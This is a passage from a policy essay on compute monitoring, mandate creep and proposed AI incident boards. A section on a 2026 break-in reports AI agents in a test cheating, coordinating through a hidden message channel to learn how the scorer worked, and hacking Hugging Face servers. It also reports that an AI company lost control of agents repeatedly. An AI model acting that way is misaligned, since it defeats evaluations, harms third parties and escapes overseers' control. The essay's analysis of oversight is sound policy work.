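A chip register would show who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Manufacturers and dealers would report every sale, and inspectors could check the chips in a building against the register. It would also show roughly how large a model each company or country could train. Customs officers would want it to catch smugglers, and intelligence services would want it to estimate a rival's strength. A foreign air force could use it as a list of targets. Iran has a similar worry about telling the IAEA where its centrifuges are. Remote control of the chips would probably come next, since finding a chip in the wrong country achieves little if nobody can switch it off.

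Many developers rent their chips, so the register would often list only Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Know-your-customer checks would fill that gap by making cloud companies verify who their large customers are and report some of them. The reports might reveal that a drug company had begun to train its own models. Sanctions officials and fraud investigators would also find these records useful. The body could later extend the checks to smaller customers, or to the people those customers serve.

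The body might also make developers report large training runs, with size measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. The size and date of a run suggest how much a company is spending and when it will release its next model. Competitors and investors would pay for that information, and foreign spies might steal it. Once officials hear about runs before they start, somebody will ask why they don't have the power to stop them.

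The most sensitive information is what the chips are doing. A chip receives only a long series of basic instructions, which do not show whether a model is for chemistry homework or chemical weapons. Network traffic is more helpful, because chips serving customers constantly exchange data with the internet, while chips training a model mostly read data stored nearby. To learn much more, inspectors might have to look at a developer's code or what users type, and police and intelligence services would want to see that too. Cryptographers hope to let a developer prove the size of a training run without revealing anything else. But if inspectors could see only the size, they would want more information whenever a small run looked dangerous.

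### Bills to track chips

The main American bill on tracking chips became weaker and then regained some of its force. The version introduced in May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have had to report disabled tracking, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

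In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of this bill, the Chip Security Act, by 42 votes to 0. ZDNet Korea reported that this version did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off (*칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026, "Chip Security Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee, obliging Nvidia and AMD to prevent smuggling"). A House committee on China still listed location verification among the bill's key provisions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

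Unnamed sources told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. The bill is not yet law, but its latest version would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove a different chip bill from the same defence package, but it now has less influence in Washington.

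An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But in the week of the agreement, Nvidia said it would require some foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use software that can track its processors for US government audits. Tracking may therefore begin before Congress votes to require it.

If Congress passes the bill, the tracking will be growth that Congress chose openly, not mandate creep. Both the 2025 text and the March version also included a clause directing Commerce to study further safeguards against chip misuse. In MacDonagh's model, inspectors ask for new powers after seeing the law fail, whereas this clause would have officials start looking for the next power immediately.

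Another bill, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would strengthen enforcement without changing its purpose. Whistleblowers who expose chip smuggling would receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, and BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

### From buying chips to renting them

Know-your-customer rules for cloud companies began as a measure against hackers, who rent servers under false names. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft such rules in January 2021. In October 2023, before they had taken effect, President Biden's order on AI added a duty to report foreigners' large training runs. Commerce then proposed rules that served both purposes. According to ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud*, the proposal would also have made American cloud companies ensure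 that foreign resellers checked their customers.

Some proposals have had more than one purpose from the start. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, recommended customer checks both to spot dangerous AI development early and to support export controls. If Congress founded a body on that plan, its inspectors could pass a customer's name to export-control officers without going beyond their original mandate. People who want the body to deal only with safety would have to object before it opened.

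Monitoring can also shrink. Biden's order required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and owners to report very large clusters of chips. Both duties lapsed after about 15 months, when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Export controls, by contrast, have expanded. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its rules, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. In May 2025 it issued guidance telling chip suppliers to treat a data centre's training of models for Chinese firms as a warning sign of possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

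The November 2026 rule turned part of that warning into a requirement. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equal to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

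The rule increases what suppliers and BIS will know in several ways.

- Suppliers must keep records of whether a data centre's customers belong, even indirectly, to restricted owners. Chips already installed can come under the rule if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- The rule also applies when a permitted customer uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Suppliers therefore have to ask about their customers' customers.
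- Data centres need no licence if the restricted companies use the chips only to recommend products or content, as an online shop does, and the exporter reports this to BIS. To claim the exemption, somebody has to know what the chips are running.

The last of these brings the most sensitive kind of information into a system that began with hardware shipments. It is easy to overlook because it makes the rule more lenient.

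BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. Congress did not, and BIS issued the rule anyway. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for all of it. BIS describes the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", and on Koops's account each step of creep looks like a logical extension at the time.

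This is the closest compute monitoring has come to mandate creep, though it does not fit perfectly. BIS published the rule and is taking comments on it until January 2027. The agency is still trying to keep advanced computing power from China, as it was in 2022. The same document repealed a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licences that BIS had never enforced. Congress may yet debate remote access too, because another bill attached to the defence act covers it.

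### Treaty proposals

A treaty would be a harder test of monitoring, since each country would want proof that the other was hiding nothing. Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would have the United States and China regulate AI together. Scott Alexander's essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the proposal's rules on chips. Factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would publish the size of their training runs and allow checks that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely.

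Plan A also says when the body's remit might need to grow. It estimates that training one leading model on ordinary phones and computers would take 5% to 10% of all those in the world, which nobody could do secretly. If production of these devices were heading for about twice its current level, governments might have to cap it or redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. Because the proposal states this in advance, people can debate the expansion before it happens, which they cannot do when a mandate grows by creep. The expansion would still involve a body founded to inspect data centres in the market for laptops.

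The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a stricter draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor groups of more than 16 H100-class chips.

Whatever limits negotiators chose, inspectors would probably repeat the IAEA's experience in Iraq. They would start by checking the data centres that governments declared, then find that the treaty would achieve little unless they could also look for undeclared ones. UNSCOM's experience suggests that some governments would also use the inspections to spy.

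### Why a fixed target needs a falling threshold

Compute monitoring faces one pressure that factory inspection does not. A boiler that is dangerous at a certain pressure will be dangerous at about the same pressure next year. But as algorithms improve, developers need less compute to train a model with a given ability. A body that wants to keep catching models with that ability therefore has to keep lowering its threshold:

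threshold after t years = starting threshold ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)ᵗ

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3 times a year. The estimate ranged from five to 14 months, or from about 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. The table uses 3 as the central case and 6, slightly above the top of that range, as the fast case.

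The conversion from FLOP to dollars assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, numbers chosen to be roughly realistic for an H100. The last row also assumes that computing gets 30% cheaper each year, which is Alexander's figure.

| | At the start | After three years, 3× a year | After three years, 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in FLOP | 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
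| Cost of the smallest covered run | $139 million | $5.1 million | $0.64 million |
| The same, if computing also gets cheaper | $139 million | $1.8 million | $0.22 million |

With a threshold of $139 million, the body deals with a few of the world's richest companies. At $5 million, it also deals with many start-ups and some universities, and at $220,000 with almost any business that takes AI seriously. Its reach grows this way even if its purpose stays the same and its officials are neither ambitious nor careless. At the slow end of the Epoch range, the threshold would fall only to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $23 million, so the pressure to expand exists in every case, but its strength is uncertain. The estimates also come from general tests of language models, and the computing power needed for a specific dangerous skill might fall faster or more slowly.

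Legislators have already allowed for such changes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and lets the Commission amend that number as algorithms improve. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data, because small models of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. A training run of that size costs about $139,000 on the same assumptions.

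A threshold tied to the largest models would move the other way. Suppose the largest run uses 10²⁷ FLOP and the body monitors anything above a tenth of that, so its threshold also starts at 10²⁶ FLOP. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute behind leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, the threshold reaches 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP after three years, and the smallest covered run costs about $8.9 billion at the original prices. By then, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 1,700.

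The rising threshold keeps the body small, but it also exempts models that the body used to consider dangerous. A model that could help someone make a virus in 2026 will still be able to in 2029, even if 20 better models exist by then. Whether that matters depends on what people have done by then to protect themselves.

### From training models to using them

A training threshold works best if a model's abilities depend mainly on the compute used to train it. But developers increasingly improve results by using more compute for inference, which means running the trained model, so that it can try several approaches to each task and check its work. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the threshold, would have no training run to report, even if it then ran 100,000 copies day and night to find flaws in other people's software.

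The body could also ask for totals of inference compute. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests that governments combine compute thresholds with control over access to inference. But totals are less informative for inference than for training. The 100,000 copies may use the same chips for the same hours whether they are attacking banks or answering a bank's customers. To tell the difference, someone has to look at what the models are doing and for whom.

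In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) give a safety reason for monitoring how computing power is used, which is to detect AI systems operating outside human control. After interviewing 14 experts, they concluded that the most reliable method is to watch traffic to the few cloud companies that run leading models, because a capable agent has to send its reasoning through one of them. They describe this as close to signals intelligence, the interception of communications by agencies such as the NSA. When they published in June 2026, they had not tested their methods on a real incident.

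Bollinger and colleagues also found that people check an AI agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, and may hand over decisions without meaning to. Detecting this, they write, requires monitoring how the human operators respond. Recording how each employee supervises an agent is surveillance by Lyon's definition, whereas recording the agent's network traffic is only monitoring a machine. A body that began by recording network traffic would have a good safety reason to start recording employees too.

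Companies already watch some of what their users do. OpenAI banned a user over messages about gun violence months before that person killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, its staff had debated whether to alert the authorities, and its leaders decided against it. After the killings, a Canadian minister summoned the company's executives to discuss when it should report users to the police. A public body with access to similar messages would find police requests at least as hard to refuse.

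### Surveillance system or ordinary regulation?

Adam Thierer argued in a 2023 study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, that global control of AI would require mass surveillance. He wrote that officials would have to watch nearly everything, because people can do AI research at home on ordinary hardware and good and bad uses rely on the same science. Scientists might then drop useful projects for fear of losing their secrets. He doubted that world leaders would agree to a "worldwide panopticon", and thought it would miss rogue researchers even if they did. In TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, he called the surveillance needed to prevent unapproved training "Orwellian".

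Thierer was mainly answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had considered worldwide surveillance as a defence against catastrophic technologies, and an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. Monitoring a few hundred data centres is a much smaller project. His point about home computers has also held up badly for the largest models. The biggest training run across multiple sites has reached only about 0.1% of the leading models' scale, according to Astral Codex Ten, and it used specialised AI chips. But the threshold calculation supports him in the longer run, because officials who keep trying to monitor every model above a fixed level of ability will eventually have to monitor hardware that ordinary people own.

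Alexander replies that Plan A would treat chips much as the United States treats addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, pharmacists enter each sale in a database that doctors can see, and nobody calls this a dystopia. He expects chip rules to move the industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of annoyance among American industries, though he admits estimates varied widely. He also notes that in January 2026 the Trump administration made chipmakers check their customers and their customers' customers, and that hardly anyone noticed.

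Both examples are less reassuring than Alexander intends. If hardly anyone noticed the customer checks, they can't have been debated much. The medicine databases have also drifted. Oregon's law let police see its prescription records only with a court order, but the federal Drug Enforcement Administration demanded some using its own subpoenas, and in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that federal law overrode Oregon's requirement. He is right that the database did not bring tyranny, but detectives got into records that the state had tried to keep from them.

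In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, who support compute governance, also warned that monitoring could expose private information and trade secrets, slow the economy and concentrate power, citing Thierer on several of these points. They proposed excluding consumer hardware and small-scale computing, and reserving controls for harms too large to put right afterwards. They also wanted thresholds reviewed at least once a year, and legal safeguards such as public comment, court review and internal watchdogs. They estimated that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the advanced chips made in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

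Their main reassurance was that a customer would have to spend at least $100 million to reach Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which ruled out individuals, university laboratories and start-ups. BIS's new rule begins at about 750 chips, which would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at the speed assumed above. The comparison is imperfect, because the new rule counts capacity instead of training runs and covers only companies from certain countries, but it shows that a high threshold in one rule does not stop officials from setting a lower one in the next. BIS also put the rule into effect before the public could comment, and the law behind it limits court review. Sastry, Heim and colleagues wanted both public comment and court review as safeguards.

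Their limits can also conflict with one another. Reviewers who track falling training costs each year will recommend a lower threshold, but the promise to leave small users alone requires a high one. Sastry, Heim and colleagues anticipated this and accept that cheap models will escape monitoring. They want society to use the delay to build defences, such as AI systems that find software flaws before attackers do. A body on those terms could stay narrow, but it would need ministers willing to leave the threshold alone in the week after somebody used an unmonitored model in an attack.

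## Would a body that investigates AI incidents drift?

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated air crashes since 1967 without gaining the power to fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Several American politicians now want a similar body for AI. Compared with a compute monitor, such a body would depend less on registers and sensors and more on people who have made mistakes and may not want to talk about them if prosecutors will hear what they say.

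### How aviation separates learning from blame

Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the only aim of air accident investigations. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes its statement that "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". Investigators must also be independent of the aviation regulator (Desjardin, 2020, *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records*). Otherwise the US regulator, the FAA, for example, would have had to judge its own part in the 737 MAX crashes.

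Annex 13 also restricts who can see interviews, cockpit voice recordings and investigators' opinions. A country may release them for another purpose, such as a trial, only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to current and future investigations. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, says in its training material that protecting these records is critical to investigators' access to evidence.

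The NTSB has five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Its staff can enter premises, test wreckage and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce evidence. The agency publishes a probable cause and recommendations. The transportation secretary must respond to the recommendations within 90 days but may reject them.

Manufacturers and airlines help the NTSB investigate, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well, but they may not send lawyers and do not write the conclusions. In 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to its records on a door panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX, after Boeing discussed unpublished findings with reporters.

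American law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages, though not out of criminal trials. The board's own regulations let courts use its factual reports, so a victim's family suing for damages can still show a jury the investigators' measurements.

The NTSB has taken on a few extra tasks, such as coordinating help for victims' families, which it has done since 1996. Its British counterparts are authorised to obtain communications data. But neither country's air accident investigators have become enforcers. One likely reason is that another body already does that job. When an American airline breaks the rules, politicians can demand action from the FAA.

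### NASA's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned only its own pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

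The FAA responded by inviting people in aviation to report their near misses. It soon concluded that they would report more if another agency received the reports, so it asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to collect them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

Each form sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has a strip at the top with the reporter's name. Analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, may telephone the reporter with questions. They then return the strip as a receipt, remove anything else that could identify people, and add the most useful reports to a public database. They destroy the originals, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, so nobody can obtain them later.

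In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to seek the reports or use them for enforcement. It can still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if four conditions are met.

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
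4. The person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name attached. Its examples of crimes are hijacking, bomb threats and drug running.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 11,992 in June 2026, according to its *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). Reporting has become easier and people fly more, so the growth does not prove that protecting people who report works. NASA expected about 85% of its aviation reports to come through airlines' own reporting programmes, according to its *Supporting Statement* for the White House budget office, so most people who report have also told their employer. NASA predicts "a significant loss of safety data" if the protections end, which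 is plausible, but NASA runs the system.

### When the police want the evidence

Protection weakens when investigators suspect a crime. Under Annex 13, they must alert the security authorities if they suspect sabotage or a hijacking. In the United States, if the attorney general decides, after consulting the NTSB's chair, that somebody may have caused a crash deliberately, the FBI takes the lead, as it did after the attacks of September 2001. The NTSB may still continue its own work.

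Negligence cases are harder, because a jury might convict someone who meant no harm. In August 2015 a vintage jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham in southern England, killing 11 people. The pilot survived and spoke to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. Sussex police asked the High Court for access to his statements, film from cockpit cameras, and the results of the investigators' tests.

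In *Chief Constable of Sussex v Secretary of State for Transport* (2016), the court gave the police the film but refused the rest, including the pilot's statements to investigators. The cameras had been installed for private and commercial reasons, so releasing the film would not discourage anyone from helping future investigators. Releasing the statements would have discouraged people, because the pilot had been required to answer the investigators' questions. A jury acquitted him of manslaughter in 2019, and we do not know whether the statements would have changed the verdict. In 2022 a coroner concluded that the victims had been unlawfully killed.

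A court that followed the Shoreham reasoning might give the police an AI company's logs, which are more like the cockpit film because the company would keep them anyway. It might withhold an interview in which an engineer explained why she ignored an alarm, since that is more like the pilot's statement.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. Perhaps 30–40% of its tasks are impossible. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave each other messages in a software store they all used.

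*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR, which tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

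No public body led an inquiry to find out what had gone wrong and how to prevent it from happening again. OpenAI investigated itself, with the security company CrowdStrike assisting its lawyers. American courts often let companies keep work done for their lawyers confidential, so this arrangement can keep findings from both prosecutors and the public.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood, but only to study part of what happened. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. It removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, citing intellectual property. The investigators'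 remit did not include whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

Wijk and colleagues had another problem that air accident investigators do not. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, read most of them. The team could not rule out that it had misled them, and they could not run the other model at all. About 7% of the transcripts also contained commands that agents had faked.

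Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for letting them in early and for extending their visit from two days to six. But OpenAI had more control over the investigation than Boeing has over an NTSB inquiry. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", by law if necessary. METR has said that investigators of such incidents should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

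### Who else wants the record

On 27 June, eleven days before agents reached the internet and began the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the software store as a message board. The on-call team advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

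A safety investigator would ask why continuing seemed reasonable that day and why the leaders responsible for incidents did not hear about the message board, while a prosecutor would ask what the on-call team knew. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intent, and it is unclear how that applies when nobody told the agents to break in. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, describes a debate over whether to use this law, Federal Trade Commission rules or new legislation.

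The FTC would compare what happened on 27 June with what OpenAI had told the public about its safeguards, because the commission can act against deceptive claims. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

An intelligence service would probably care more about the agents' methods than about who was at fault. The agents found flaws in widely used software that its maker did not know about. Within 13 hours of first running code on a Hugging Face server, they had administrator access to several of the company's systems. The service could use details of how they did this to defend its own country's networks or to attack another's.

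Several officials have already acted. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in a consumer-protection investigation (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued the company, accusing it of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate controls, misleading the public and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, "OpenAI sued over security failings in the development of its AI models").

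California's complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* ("California sues OpenAI over cybersecurity violations") relays this from NBC News. If the numbers are right, the state's lawyers learned about a wider pattern that OpenAI had kept out of METR and Redwood's investigation. The complaint also puts the number of attacking agents at about 700, as METR and Redwood did. The next company to have such an incident may notice that OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and that they published figures that later matched those in a lawsuit against it.

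### Where AI companies have to report

Developers of the largest models already have legal duties to report some incidents, or soon will. The table compares these duties with NASA's system.

| | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the recipient can do with it | Is it shielded from enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Send it to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government, and publish anonymised summaries | No, but it is exempt from public-records requests |
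| New York, from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Oversee developers and publish yearly reports | No |
| European Union | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Open an investigation that can end in a fine | No, but officials must keep it confidential |
| NASA | NASA | 10 days, to avoid a penalty | Warn others, without names | Yes, except for crimes and accidents |

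In California, a developer must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and can make that report to the police. The Office of Emergency Services is a little like NASA in that it does not punish anyone. But it may pass reports to other agencies, and the attorney general is free to rely on them. Bonta's complaint does not show that his figures came from such reports. In the EU, by contrast, the body that receives the report can also fine the company.

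It isn't clear that the Hugging Face break-in had to be reported. Most of California's categories of reportable incident require death or injury. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's reporting duty applies to models on the European market, and about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal model.

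Congress has given cyber reports more protection. Under a 2022 law, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report serious attacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and regulators may not punish a company based on information they know only from its report.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, including a duty to report incidents (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could seek civil or criminal penalties if the company disobeyed (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*).

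### Two proposals for an AI incident board

The board proposed in Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act comes closest to an NTSB for AI. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* presents it as an answer to the complaint that AI companies largely investigate their own breaches. The board could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings, but it would not regulate anyone. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

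*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on several AI and cybersecurity bills, including the ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on 18 November 2026. The Act would set up a board inside CISA. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the board would vote on which incidents to review, but would have no enforcement powers and could not assign civil or criminal liability. This resembles Annex 13, except that Annex 13 requires independence, whereas this board would have to report on its own agency if CISA had ignored a warning before an attack.

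The United States tried something similar with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created in 2021. It had no subpoena power, but in 2024 it published a severe report on security failures at Microsoft. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone networks. A board that Congress established by law would be harder to close, but a president might still remove its members. In 2025 President Trump removed Alvin Brown, the vice-chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, before his term had ended.

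An AI board would therefore be at least as likely to end up too weak as to become an enforcement agency. If its mandate did grow, the pressure to expand it would probably come after a disaster. No American agency regulates AI models as the FAA regulates aircraft, so a board that had just explained how a model killed people might be the only public body that understood the problem. Ministers or legislators could easily decide to give it the power to shut the model down as well. Giving that power to another agency first, as the FRONTIER Act would, might help keep the board's mandate narrow.

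But a stronger enforcer would also have more use for the board's files. The Justice Department's new task force, for example, could ask for interviews and near-miss reports even if the board gained no new powers. Neither bill would turn the board into an enforcer, so the main risk of drift is that enforcers could obtain the information it collects.

### What does not carry over from aviation

NASA can hide one pilot's mistake among the nearly 12,000 reports it receives each month, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models. If a board published an anonymous report about hundreds of AI agents sharing a message board, people in the industry would quickly guess which company was involved. To prevent this, the board might have to delay such reports and combine several incidents, which would make its warnings slower and vaguer.

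Trade secrets are also a bigger obstacle in AI than in aviation. Aircraft makers must show a regulator their designs before anyone may fly in them, whereas AI companies keep their training methods secret. But those methods may be the cause of an incident. The main model at Hugging Face had been trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and a rival or a foreign government would like to know exactly how. The NTSB can generally keep trade secrets out of its published reports. An AI board would need the same power, and some way to check that companies were not claiming trade secrecy to hide mistakes.

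Aviation's rules are hard to copy because AI incidents overlap more with crime. Few pilots who stray into the wrong airspace have committed a crime, so NASA seldom needs its exception for criminal reports. When an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, a report of the incident resembles a report of hacking. Under aviation's wording, that report might go to the Justice Department with names attached. An AI scheme would need a narrower exception, perhaps one that applies only when a person deliberately told a model to attack, or knew that it was attacking and let it continue. The second condition might still cover the on-call team of 27 June.

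Finally, the records may contain other people's conversations. The logs from ExploitGym came from tests, so they held no conversations with ChatGPT's users, although agents had copied private data from Hugging Face into some of the places where they stored their work. But logs from an incident involving a public chatbot might include a stranger's medical history or a confession to a crime, whereas a cockpit recorder captures a few people at work. Once investigators hold such logs, others may ask for them. In a copyright case, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give newspapers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

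### Would protection let negligent firms escape?

The most obvious objection to protecting companies that report incidents is that a careless company could escape penalties by confessing. Aviation's version prevents much of this because it protects the report but not the event itself, and excludes the most serious cases. Even with such a rule, Alabama and California could have pursued OpenAI, because Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

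Protecting companies from penalties over incidents they report achieves more when nobody else is likely to find out. Suppose a near miss would bring a company a $10 million penalty if officials learned of it, and failing to report it would add California's maximum of $1 million. If officials have a 5% chance of discovering it, staying silent costs the company an expected $550,000, while an unprotected report costs $10 million. Protection could persuade the company to report. If a victim has already gone to the press, the company saves almost nothing by staying silent, and protection mainly benefits the company.

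So the case for protection is strong for near misses but weak for incidents with victims. The undisclosed incidents that California alleges are near misses if nobody outside OpenAI was harmed. Even for near misses, protection can make prosecution harder. Prosecutors may struggle to prove that their evidence came from somewhere other than the protected report, and a company might report everything quickly in the hope of spoiling a later case.

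NASA's scheme also protects individuals rather than airlines. The FAA has a separate programme that lets airlines avoid fines if they disclose a violation and fix it. An AI scheme could start with employees, who understandably fear losing their jobs or being prosecuted and are often the only ones who know why an alarm went unanswered. Workers reported fewer hazards when they feared deportation, even though OSHA had no part in deportations, so engineers may stay silent unless the promise of protection binds prosecutors as well as the board. The company could still face a lawsuit based on its logs.

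## Which legal and technical limits keep a mandate narrow?

An AI incident board can credibly promise engineers that prosecutors will not read their reports only if something stops prosecutors from getting them. A body that monitors computing power needs similar protection from tax inspectors, detectives and spies. Lawmakers can limit which tasks inspectors take on, who sees what they learn, or how much they learn. No study appears to have compared similar inspectorates with and without a given limit, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases.

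### A treaty against extra duties

Article 3(2) of the ILO's *C81 Labour Inspection Convention 1947* lets governments give labour inspectors further duties only if these do not interfere with "the effective discharge of their primary duties" or damage their authority and impartiality. Their primary duties are to enforce the law on working conditions, advise people on how to follow it, and report abuses that the law does not cover. MacDonagh's Victorian officers also reported such abuses, so the Convention leaves labour inspection room to grow within its own field.

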